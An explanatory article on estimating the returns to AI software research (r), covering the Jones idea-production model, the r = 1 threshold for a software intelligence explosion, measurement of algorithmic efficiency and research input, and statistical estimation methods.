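# Estimating the returns to AI software research, and how one-off gains affect the estimate

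## What the software-returns parameter measures

Economists and AI forecasters use the returns to software research, usually written r, to describe how much algorithmic progress a given increase in research produces. r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Algorithmic efficiency, A in the equations below, doubles when a program needs half as much computation to reach the same level of performance. Research input, I, is the effort behind the progress, which different studies have counted in staff, published authors, tests or dollars. Many models of future AI progress contain r, and they behave very differently depending on whether it is above or below 1.

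If a field's research input doubles every year while its efficiency triples, then efficiency doubles log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, times for each doubling of input, so r is about 1.6. Dividing the ordinary percentage growth rates, 200% for efficiency and 100% for input, would wrongly give 2. For this reason the literature mostly uses continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. These are 0.69 for a doubling and 1.10 for a tripling, and their ratio is again about 1.6.

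This division is the growth-ratio estimate, the simplest way to get a value for r. It requires only two growth rates. Judging whether the ratio would hold if input grew faster, stopped growing, or came from the AI systems themselves requires a theory.

### The Jones model

Most work on r starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

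(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. On the right, the constant θ (theta) sets the scale and depends on the units of A and I. The two exponents determine how strongly the growth rate responds to A and I.

λ (lambda) describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to research input applied at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5 they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the economists' name for this, the "stepping-on-toes effect".

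β (beta) describes how fast further improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same research team can sustain to 71% of what it was. Ord's name for this is the "fishing-out effect": the easy catches go first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of catches that AI research has already landed. One is removing duplicated text from training data that developers had scraped from the web. The other is correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on. Nobody can make either discovery again.

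In the Jones model r equals λ/β. To see why the ratio is the number that counts, multiply both sides of the equation by A^β. The left side becomes A^(β−1) dA/dt, which is 1/β times the rate of change of A^β. Adding up over time from t1 to t2 then gives

A(t2)^β − A(t1)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

Accumulated research therefore adds to A^β rather than directly to A. When λ = 1, the integral is the cumulative research input between the two dates. If the starting level A(t1)^β is small enough to ignore, A^β is proportional to cumulative input, so A is proportional to cumulative input raised to the power 1/β. Doubling cumulative input then multiplies efficiency A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β doublings, and 1/β equals r when λ = 1.

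If λ = 1, the same algebra implies that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before it. That factor is about 1.5 at r = 1.6, 2 at r = 1, and 4 at r = 0.5.

Ignoring the starting level can put the estimate well below the true value when the record is short. Suppose β = 0.5, so that r = 2, and A is 1 at the start of the record. Research since then has raised A^β from 1 to 2, which puts A at 4. Doubling that amount of research raises A^β to 3 (not 4) and A to 9. This is a gain of about 1.2 doublings, compared with the 2 predicted by the formula. The gap arises because earlier research produced the starting level, and a count of input that begins in the first year of data omits that research.

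When λ is below 1, the gain from doubling cumulative input depends on how a lab doubles it. Keeping the same staff for twice as long yields 1/β doublings of efficiency, because the researchers interfere with each other's work no more than before. Having twice the staff from the start yields only λ/β doublings, which is the value of r.

### Yearly and cumulative input

The opening example used yearly research input, and the derivation used the cumulative total. Under steady exponential growth the choice makes no difference, because the cumulative total stays a fixed multiple of yearly input and both double in the same time. For example, if yearly input is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the cumulative total is 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, and by the fifth year the total is growing by a factor of 2.07, already close to 2.

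Efficiency, A, also settles into a constant growth rate. The right side of the Jones equation must then stay constant, so the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in I^λ. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I, so the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of I is λ/β. The growth-ratio estimate therefore recovers r for any value of λ, provided the field has been growing steadily for long enough.

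The readings differ when the growth rate of input changes. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of AI takeoff appears again below, gives an example in the summary published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He supposes that growth in yearly spending on hardware research switches from 5% to 17%. Growth in cumulative spending rises more slowly, passing 10% only after about eight years, because earlier, smaller budgets still make up most of the total. During that time, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of yearly input would greatly underestimate r. If the true r were 1, and λ = 1, efficiency would grow by less than 10% a year while yearly input grew by 17%, so the ratio would be below 0.6.

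Faster growth shortens the lag but doesn't remove it. If yearly input growth jumped from 20% to 86%, roughly Tadepalli's estimate of staff growth at the leading AI companies since late 2022, the growth rate of cumulative input would take about four years to reach nine-tenths of the new rate. That is a large part of the period covered by data on language models.

### The threshold at r = 1

So far research input has come from outside the model: somebody hires more people. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of the research, on a fixed stock of computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through this case. Let A measure how many hours of human-equivalent research a lab gets from a given number of computer operations. When A doubles, the same chips run twice as much research, so I = kA for some constant k that reflects the amount of hardware.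 Putting this into the Jones equation gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ k^λ A^(λ−β)

The sign of λ − β determines whether progress accelerates or slows. If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI is improving its own software while hardware stays fixed. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant.

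If λ = 1, as before, each doubling of efficiency doubles the automated workforce, and the next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. At r = 1, the workforce and the required research both double, so the next doubling takes exactly as long as the last. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the required research, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

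For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then r is 1.5 and each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinite series of doublings takes 7.7 years in total. If the values are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last, so the tenth takes about 3.5 times as long as the first.

The equation predicts infinite efficiency in 7.7 years, so it must stop holding before then. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes efficiency would literally become infinite, and expects some limit missing from the model to take over first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, likewise note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. How much progress would come before that is unknown.

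The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. Halving both exponents in the example, to λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, leaves r at 1.5, but each doubling now takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%, and the whole series takes about 15 years instead of under 8. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree by a factor of two about the speed of an explosion if they use different exponents.

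Papers use different notation for returns to software research, so their values can be confused. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the condition as φ + λ > 1, where φ (phi) is 1 − β. This is equivalent to λ/β > 1. Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has its threshold at 1 but differs from λ/β away from the threshold. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

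The derivation assumes that I = kA, and how safe this is depends on which kind of efficiency A measures. If A is the efficiency of running a model, the proportionality follows almost by arithmetic, since halving the computation per researcher doubles the number of researchers. If A is the efficiency of training a model, doubling it produces a better model rather than more copies. Chan and colleagues call the assumption that research labour still rises in proportion "potentially questionable". Epoch AI notes that some of its own estimates are based on training efficiency or on how much data a system needs, so 1 is not a meaningful threshold for all of them. The derivation also treats thinking as the only input to research. If experiments need scarce computing power as well, the threshold for an explosion could be much higher.

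### From growth economics to AI forecasting

Jones was modifying an earlier theory of growth by the economist Paul Romer (1990), not writing about AI. Romer's theory corresponds to β = 0 and λ = 1. In it, ideas never get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Jones let β be positive. A constant number of researchers then produces slower and slower growth, and steady productivity growth requires a research workforce that keeps growing.

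Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied this empirically in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), where they called λ/β the "returns to research effort". They compared growth in research with growth in results across fields including computer chips, crop yields and medicine. According to Epoch AI, they found an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, and Epoch AI's own replication gave 0.25. At these values, research input has to double three or four times for productivity to double once. Such an economy would be far below the threshold if ideas were the only thing feeding back into research.

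Connecting r to AI means letting the technology supply its own researchers, an idea that predates the current wave of papers. Ord traces it to the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999), who both modelled AI labour speeding up Moore's law. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two founding works for the economics literature. These are a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion and colleagues on automation and economic growth, and Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which brought a measured r into AI forecasting.

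Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He measured this gap in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling efficiency counts as much as doubling physical computation. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, hardware price-performance and spending, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates.

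The returns parameter converts research budgets into the software part of this sum. Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative software research produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. He guessed that cumulative research would grow by 25% a year once governments and companies recognized AI's value, so he projected that software would improve by 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, a year. He used the same method for hardware, where the data are better, and found 5.2 doublings of computation per dollar for each doubling of research. He described the numbers in that part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". That description fits the software figure better than the hardware one, because he had only growth in the number of paper authors to measure software research input and a handful of benchmarks to measure output.

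### Returns are not the rate of progress

The returns parameter, r, measures how fast efficiency, A, has risen relative to the research behind it, and it has no unit of time. People often confuse r with the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the growth rate of A alone, measured per year.

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of the rate of software progress for language models. One puts progress in pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text, at a factor of 3 a year. Two others, which cover the whole process of building a model, give factors of 3.5 and 10. Calculating r requires dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of research input. If staff grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, which is Tadepalli's figure, the three estimates would imply returns of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.7. If staff grew fourfold a year, the threefold estimate would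 imply returns of 0.8, so the same rate of progress can put r above or below the threshold, depending on staff growth.

Davidson's hardware figures show that r can be high even when progress is slow. Between 2006 and 2022, the computation that a dollar buys on graphics processors grew by about 28% a year, which is slow by the standards of AI software. But cumulative research input grew by only 5.4% a year, which gives an r of 5.2.

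The difference also matters for extrapolation. In the opening example, efficiency was tripling every year. With λ = 1, if the field's staff stopped growing, r would stay at 1.6, but each doubling of efficiency would take about one and a half times as long as the one before. Progress was fast partly because staff kept growing, so anyone who projects the past pace forward is assuming, often without saying so, that hiring will continue.

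### Why a few large gains matter

In Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates, the central values for software are fairly close to 1, and nearly all of the ranges include 1. A modest change in measured progress can therefore move an estimate across 1, the threshold between acceleration and slowdown.

Suppose that over some period a field's research input grew 32-fold and its efficiency 64-fold. That is five doublings of input and six of efficiency, so r = 1.2. Suppose also that one discovery in the middle of the period accounted for a fourfold gain, or two of the six doublings. The rest of the work then produced four doublings from the same five doublings of input, which gives r = 0.8. Which value is the better guide to the future depends on whether discoveries of that size will keep coming, and one example in one series is very weak evidence of how often they come.

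A long record would ease the problem because it would include many large gains, and their average would be informative, but software records are short. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Epoch AI had only one average rate of efficiency growth per field, which isn't enough to tell whether progress was steady or came in one leap. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, has a much more detailed record because its developers estimate the gain from each update. Erdil and colleagues found a conspicuous jump in that record in 2020, when the developers added a neural network.

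## What counts as software progress and as research input

Few kinds of software have a record as detailed as Stockfish's. For the rest, researchers cannot directly observe efficiency or research input, the two series that r compares, so they have to construct both. Changing what they count can therefore change r as much as changing the statistical method.

### What efficiency can mean

Most estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, which concerns the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Inference efficiency concerns the computation needed to run the finished model. The two rose at similar speeds in image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to train a classifier to a fixed accuracy halved every 16 months, while the computation needed to run one halved every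 13 to 15 months.

For language models the comparison is harder, because the evidence on inference comes mostly from prices. Chan and colleagues cite price falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year for reaching a given milestone, such as GPT-4's level on a mathematics test. Cheaper hardware explains part of that fall, and competition between sellers may explain more. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a study that tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices. The study found a remaining gain of about 3-fold a year. Nobody knows how close the values of r would be for the two kinds of efficiency, and Chan and colleagues think a proper estimate would combine them.

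Sample efficiency, or how much data a system needs, is one component of training efficiency, and other components can worsen as it improves. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, needed 11 times fewer passes through the training images than its 2012 predecessor AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much computation, so training efficiency improved only 4.3-fold. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half the computation per pass, a 44-fold improvement.

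*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, similarly splits growth in effective compute into growth in "effective parameters" and growth in "effective data". The two growth rates add up to the total because training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the amount of data. Ho has since written that the total was fairly stable, but that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain from one part to the other. An r calculated from sample efficiency alone would therefore be unstable too.

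Further gains come after pretraining, when developers train a model on demonstrations, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also by Ho, collects the available estimates. Individual post-training techniques have usually improved performance as much as a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute would. For early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the equivalent increase was about 10-fold on some science and mathematics tests. There are few estimates of the yearly rate beyond an informal figure of 3-fold from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) multiplies this by a 3-fold gain in pretraining to get 9-fold a year. Raising the yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold doubles the growth of efficiency on the logarithmic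 scale that r uses, so r also doubles if the input series stays the same.

### Holding performance fixed

The more direct way to measure efficiency is to choose a level of performance and track the computation needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown chose AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match it, a model had to include the right label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and stopped each one when it reached that accuracy. They calculated the computation used by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them. The computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

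Measuring software progress involves choices that affect the result. Changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) declined over a run often altered the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. The stopping point also matters. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its creators had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, or 4.9 doublings instead of 5.5, and any r calculated from it would be a tenth lower.

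A larger problem is that the method cannot measure the first appearance of a capability. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so there was no earlier amount of computation to compare, and the series leaves out AlexNet's own improvement. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much computation. They therefore think 44-fold probably underestimates progress in image recognition.

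The result also depends on the task. On a translation benchmark, the same method gave a 61-fold gain in three years, ending with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. For language modelling, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. But GPT-2 is now a very easy target, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on the scale of training.

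Retraining recent frontier models is too expensive, so researchers look for published models that happen to perform similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists such matches, with reductions in training compute from 2-fold to 400-fold a year and a median of about 10-fold. The paper calls the method quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, this is a 5-fold gain in a month, or roughly 240 million-fold in a year.

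### Fitting a model to many systems

The alternative is to write an equation that relates performance to computation, data and date, and fit it to many systems at once. This uses every system in the data and doesn't require any two to match. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*) did this for ImageNet classifiers and found that the computation needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a halving time of 8.4 months for language models, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

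Ho's model assumes that software quality grows exponentially and depends only on the date. It therefore spreads a sudden improvement along a smooth curve and treats all laboratories as equally good at any given moment, an assumption Ho now calls "clearly false". Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that dropping this assumption could change the estimate a great deal. According to Ho, true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the published estimate.

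*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats efficiency as the performance gain that remains after accounting for computation. It measures performance by the time horizon used by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent completes half of the time. The paper first compares models of different sizes within two families that keep the training method nearly constant. In this comparison, a 1% increase in training compute went with a time horizon about 0.45% longer.

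METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Training compute alone would have had to grow at 1.19/0.454, or about 2.6 a year, to produce that. It actually grew more slowly, and subtracting its growth rate left 1.265 a year for efficiency, a factor of about 3.5 a year.

The result is sensitive to small errors in the first step. If the response to computation were 0.40 instead of 0.454, the same subtraction would give a factor of about 5. The 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37, and the response is estimated from only two families of models.

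Erdil and colleagues compare the problem to measuring national productivity, which economists also calculate as a remainder. Adding another factor to the model leaves less growth for efficiency to explain, which lowers r even if the research series is unchanged. Leaving out some computation raises r. Many small models learn from the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, but the usual accounts include only the small model's computation. DistilBERT kept 97% of its parent model's performance with 3% of the training compute. This is counted as a gain of more than 30-fold, even though the parent had to be trained first.

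### Current estimates of the rate

| Source | Gain per year | Interval | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold, usually rounded to 3 | 1.8 to 6.3; with updated data, 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining only |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 | Gains in time horizon, including some from post-training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-, 10- or 20-fold, depending on the method | 2 to 50 for the 6-fold figure | Mostly pretraining |
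| Epoch AI (Ho's 2026 best guess) | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | All training, including post-training |

The familiar figure of 3-fold a year is rounded up from 2.7, the yearly equivalent of an 8.4-month halving time, and the rounding alone raises r by 11%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold, which matches the original interval. The updated data give a far wider interval, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. These endpoints correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.41 and 4.16 a year, so the numerator of r is uncertain by a factor of ten, even before including any uncertainty in research input.

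Cunningham and colleagues list the 3.5-fold figure under the entire process of building a model, while Ho lists it as mostly pretraining. Both descriptions have some basis, because time horizon reflects skills that models acquire in post-training, but there is little public data on how much computation post-training uses. The 10-fold figure is the only one in the table meant to cover everything, and it is based on the least calculation. It is Ho's judgement after reading all the others, and Ho adds that it might change from one day to the next.

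It is also risky to divide the rate of efficiency growth from one period by staff growth from another, because efficiency may not grow at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in about April 2024. The index also reflects growth in computation, so the speedup does not show that efficiency growth doubled.

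### Counting research input

Published research is the easiest input to count, because the record is public and goes back decades. Some studies count papers and others count the distinct people who wrote them. Neither count includes computing power or work that companies don't publish.

Using headcount at the leading companies avoids the second problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of 2-fold to 3-fold growth a year, one for total staff at frontier labs over 2023–2025 and one for Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024. Whitfill and colleagues use 1.6-fold for OpenAI. These totals generally include people who do no research. If a company's sales team grows faster than its research team, headcount overstates the growth of research input and makes the estimate of r too low.

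Experimental compute is a third candidate for the research input. About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Whitfill and colleagues make experimental compute the only input in their main model, arguing that computing power may limit research more than people do. They had to infer how much OpenAI used. They estimated the company's computing costs over time from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, converted dollars into operations by guessing which chips it used, and assumed that experiments took a constant share.

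Total spending covers both people and machines, but it needs to be adjusted for prices. Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by researchers' wages, which works less well when much of the money is spent on chips. Suppose spending triples in a year, with half going to salaries, which rise 10%, and half to computation, which gets 30% cheaper. Dividing by wages gives 2.7-fold growth in real input, while an index that reflects both prices gives 3.4-fold growth. Erdil and colleagues add that the newest recruit may be less productive than the average researcher, so even a wage-adjusted budget can overstate what extra money buys.

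### Narrow and broad definitions

Any of these measures depends on whose work is counted. For chess engines, the input could be the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone who researches game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field the narrow count often grows far faster because it starts from a lower base, which lowers the estimate of r.

Narrow counts also miss spillovers, the benefits that one field gets from another's research. For example, the transformer depends on residual connections, which came to language models from computer vision. These connections add a layer's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed them, even though their work contributed to the efficiency of language models.

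Academics are the largest group missing from lab headcounts, and including them raises r if universities are growing more slowly than companies. Suppose that in one year the labs grow from 1,000 researchers to 2,500, while the number of academics in relevant fields grows from 10,000 to 12,000. If efficiency triples over that year, counting only lab researchers gives an r of 1.2. With academics included, the workforce grows by 32%, from 11,000 to 14,500, and r is 4.0.

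Counting every academic as equal to a lab researcher probably overstates what academics contribute. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale, and few academics can test their ideas on the largest models. If each academic counts for a tenth of a lab researcher, the same example gives an r of 1.8. That weight is a guess, and changing it moves r by more than most statistical corrections would.

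Chan and colleagues note that too broad a definition of research input counts people whose work doesn't affect the output. This error matters when the number of those people grows at a different rate from the number of people whose work does affect it.

Erdil and colleagues found that picking the input series that best explains the efficiency series often fails, because no available measure fits significantly better than assuming that research input has no effect (λ = 0). Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they considered the falling price of light. They dropped the case because too many kinds of research had contributed, from electric generators to LEDs.

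### Weighting inputs by spending

Cunningham and colleagues propose combining the inputs instead of choosing between them. Their formula for the growth of research input is

g_R = S_L g_L + S_E g_E + S_K g_K

Here L is human researchers, E is experimental compute, and K is inference compute used for research, which runs AI systems as coders or research assistants. Each g is a continuous growth rate, and each S is that input's share of research spending.

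The argument for using spending shares as weights is that a lab wants the most research for its money. If another dollar of salaries produced more progress than another dollar of experiments, the lab would move money into salaries until the returns were equal. At that point, a 1% increase in an input that takes 30% of the budget raises total research input, R, by 0.3%. This assumes that doubling every input doubles R, but the assumption doesn't matter because λ absorbs any difference. If labs allocate money badly, the shares still reflect what their managers believe each input contributes.

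In principle, subtracting the spend-weighted growth of input prices from the growth of total spending gives the same quantity.

Cunningham and colleagues set the growth of both staff and experimental compute at about ln 3, a tripling each year, and treated inference compute as too small to count. When all inputs grow at the same rate, their shares don't affect r, which helps because nobody outside the labs knows the shares. With efficiency also tripling, r is exactly 1.

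The decision to leave out inference compute may already be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a continuous growth rate of about 9.2 a year. If inference compute had 5% of the spending weight and the other inputs kept growing at ln 3 (about 1.1) a year, total input growth would rise from 1.1 to 1.5. With efficiency still tripling each year, r would fall from 1 to 0.73. Cunningham and colleagues defend the omission partly by noting that their efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study, which predates the surge.

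The formula also leaves out data. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the measured progress, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. If the efficiency series includes gains from better data, the research input should include spending on data. If that spending has grown faster than the other inputs, leaving it out makes r too high.

### The same progress under different inputs

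Even with the same output series, published growth rates for research inputs can put r above or below 1. The third column of the table below uses a yearly tripling of efficiency, and the last column uses Ho's 10-fold rate. Staff growth is the 1.6-fold figure for OpenAI, and compute growth is the 3.3-fold yearly increase in AI chips that Cunningham and colleagues use for experimental compute. The combined row gives salaries one third of the weight, close to their share of model development costs in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

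| Input measure | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 3-fold | r if efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 1.6-fold | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| AI chips | 3.3-fold | 0.92 | 1.9 |
| One third staff, two thirds chips | 2.6-fold | 1.15 | 2.4 |

The first two rows differ by a factor of 2.5 because each credits all of the progress to one input. Counting only staff ignores the growth of computing power, so researchers appear more productive than they were. The combined row is more defensible, but it is sensitive to the estimate of staff growth. If staff grew 3-fold, the top of the range for frontier labs, instead of 1.6-fold, r in the third column would fall from 1.15 to 0.95.

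These ratios describe past growth, when people and machines increased together. If only one of them grew, r would depend on how well they substitute for each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examined this substitution with data on four labs from 2014 to 2024, and the two versions of its model produced opposite results.

### What the labs could publish

A few companies have most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024, including compute used in post-training, which would improve the output series. For inputs, they ask for staff numbers by seniority and by role (researcher or engineer), and for spending over time on experimental compute and on inference for research. They also want total yearly research spending, published with a price index that each lab would build itself, because no existing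 index suits a budget in which compute gets cheaper but wages do not.

They also suggest experiments. A lab could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare the results, but this would be expensive. The same experiment with AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

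All of this would be voluntary, but Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring labs to report such figures to governments and outside auditors. They single out how research spending is divided between people, experiments and AI labour as necessary for estimating r.

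## How the parameter is estimated from historical data

The estimate of r depends on the statistical method as well as on the two data series. Erdil and colleagues compare four methods: dividing growth rates, linear regression, maximum likelihood and Bayesian updating. Regression and maximum likelihood need many dated observations of efficiency, and very few exist for AI, so most published values of r for AI come from dividing growth rates or Bayesian updating.

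### Dividing the growth rates

The growth-ratio estimate, r = g_A / g_I, needs only the average growth rates of efficiency and research input, but it assumes that growth has been steady. An equation in Cunningham and colleagues shows how large the error is otherwise. Taking logarithms of the Jones equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(log g_A)/dt = λ g_I − β g_A

Rearranging gives

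g_A / g_I = λ/β − [d(log g_A)/dt] / (β g_I)

The ratio is therefore below r while progress is speeding up and above r while it is slowing down. For example, if β is 0.5, input grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year, and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 10% a year, the ratio is about 0.2 below r.

The method fails completely when research input is constant. Suppose a team of fixed size raises efficiency from 1 to 2 in one year, and from 2 to 4 over the next two years. Input growth is zero, so the ratio has no finite value. But the record does contain information about β. For three dates t0, t1 and t2, the integrated Jones equation implies

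[(A2/A0)^β − 1] / [(A1/A0)^β − 1] = (∫ I^λ dt from t0 to t2) / (∫ I^λ dt from t0 to t1)

The right side is 3, because the team had worked three times as long by the last date. β = 1 solves the equation, since (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3. This holds for any value of λ, because the team's size never changed and the data therefore provide no evidence about the effect of changing it. So r could be 1 or 0.5, depending on whether λ is 1 or 0.5.

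Erdil and colleagues recommend this equation over the plain ratio for anyone who already has a value for λ. They also show that the plain ratio works without exponential growth if input keeps rising and λ is large, because the most recent and largest input then dominates the integral. The ratio can be far off when λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, it gives 2.4, while maximum likelihood on the same data gives 0.83.

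Bloom and colleagues used a different shortcut for the US economy. They assumed λ = 1 and calculated research productivity, P, which is the growth rate of A divided by research input. They then compared its fall with the rise in A:

β = log(P1/P2) / log(A2/A1)

This gave β = 3.1, and so r = 0.32. The growth ratio for the same data is 0.27, which is productivity growth of 1.41% a year divided by research growth of 5.15% a year. Erdil and colleagues estimate that the shortcut is off by a few percent in this case. They still advise against it, because anyone with enough data to use it could use a better method.

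### Regression on logarithms

Taking logarithms of the Jones equation turns its product into a sum:

log(growth rate of A) = log θ − β log A + λ log I + error

Ordinary linear regression can estimate the three unknowns. Each observation covers one interval, such as a month, and consists of efficiency at the start and the average research input and efficiency growth over the interval. Estimating three unknowns requires at least three intervals, or four to allow for even the simplest kind of random error, and a reliable estimate requires far more.

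The method fails when efficiency doesn't rise in every interval, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. US productivity, for example, fell between 1976 and 1983. The same problem arises in software whenever no one beats the existing record during an interval. Longer intervals would average out the flat periods, but the equation treats input as roughly constant within each interval, which is less accurate for longer ones. Erdil and colleagues found no principled way to solve this problem.

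### Why λ and β are hard to separate

The regression equation also makes it easy to see a problem that affects every method. Suppose efficiency and input both start at 1 and grow exponentially. Then log I equals (g_I/g_A) log A at every date, and the two terms with exponents merge into one:

−β log A + λ log I = (λ g_I/g_A − β) log A

The data can determine only the value in brackets. Because efficiency is growing at a constant rate, that value is zero, so λ/β = g_A/g_I. The record therefore determines r, but not λ and β individually.

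If efficiency and input both double every year, λ = β = 0.2 and λ = β = 2 both fit perfectly. At 0.2, extra researchers hardly affect the pace of progress, and ideas hardly get harder to find. At 2, doubling the staff quadruples the pace, and doubling efficiency cuts it to a quarter. Only a departure from the trend could distinguish the two cases. For example, if a funding cut halved the staff, the pace would immediately drop by 13% with values of 0.2 and by 75% with values of 2.

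Real series never match this perfectly, but they can come close. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb: if the logarithms of efficiency and input have a correlation of ρ, then n observations count as only about n(1 − ρ²) for separating the exponents. At a correlation of 0.9, a hundred observations count as about 19.

People who need both exponents usually assume one of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the whole economy, and notes that λ is difficult to disentangle from β. The ratio λ/β is 0.31, almost the same as the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues got from λ = 1 and β = 3.1.

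### Maximum likelihood

Research depends partly on luck, and the Jones equation leaves luck out. Maximum likelihood starts from a version of the equation that includes it. One of the versions in Erdil and colleagues is

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The term with dt is the Jones equation. In the other term, dW is a random shock that averages zero, and σ (sigma) sets the size of the shocks. The exponents in the random term are half as large because independent shocks partly cancel. If I^λ rises fourfold, expected progress also rises fourfold, but the typical deviation from it only doubles.

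For any choice of θ, β, λ and σ, this equation gives a probability density for each step in the record, from one observed efficiency to the next. Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of the whole record:

L = f(A2 | A1) × f(A3 | A2) × … × f(An | An−1)

A computer then searches for the parameter values that maximize L. The method can handle periods of decline because a bad shock can outweigh the expected progress.

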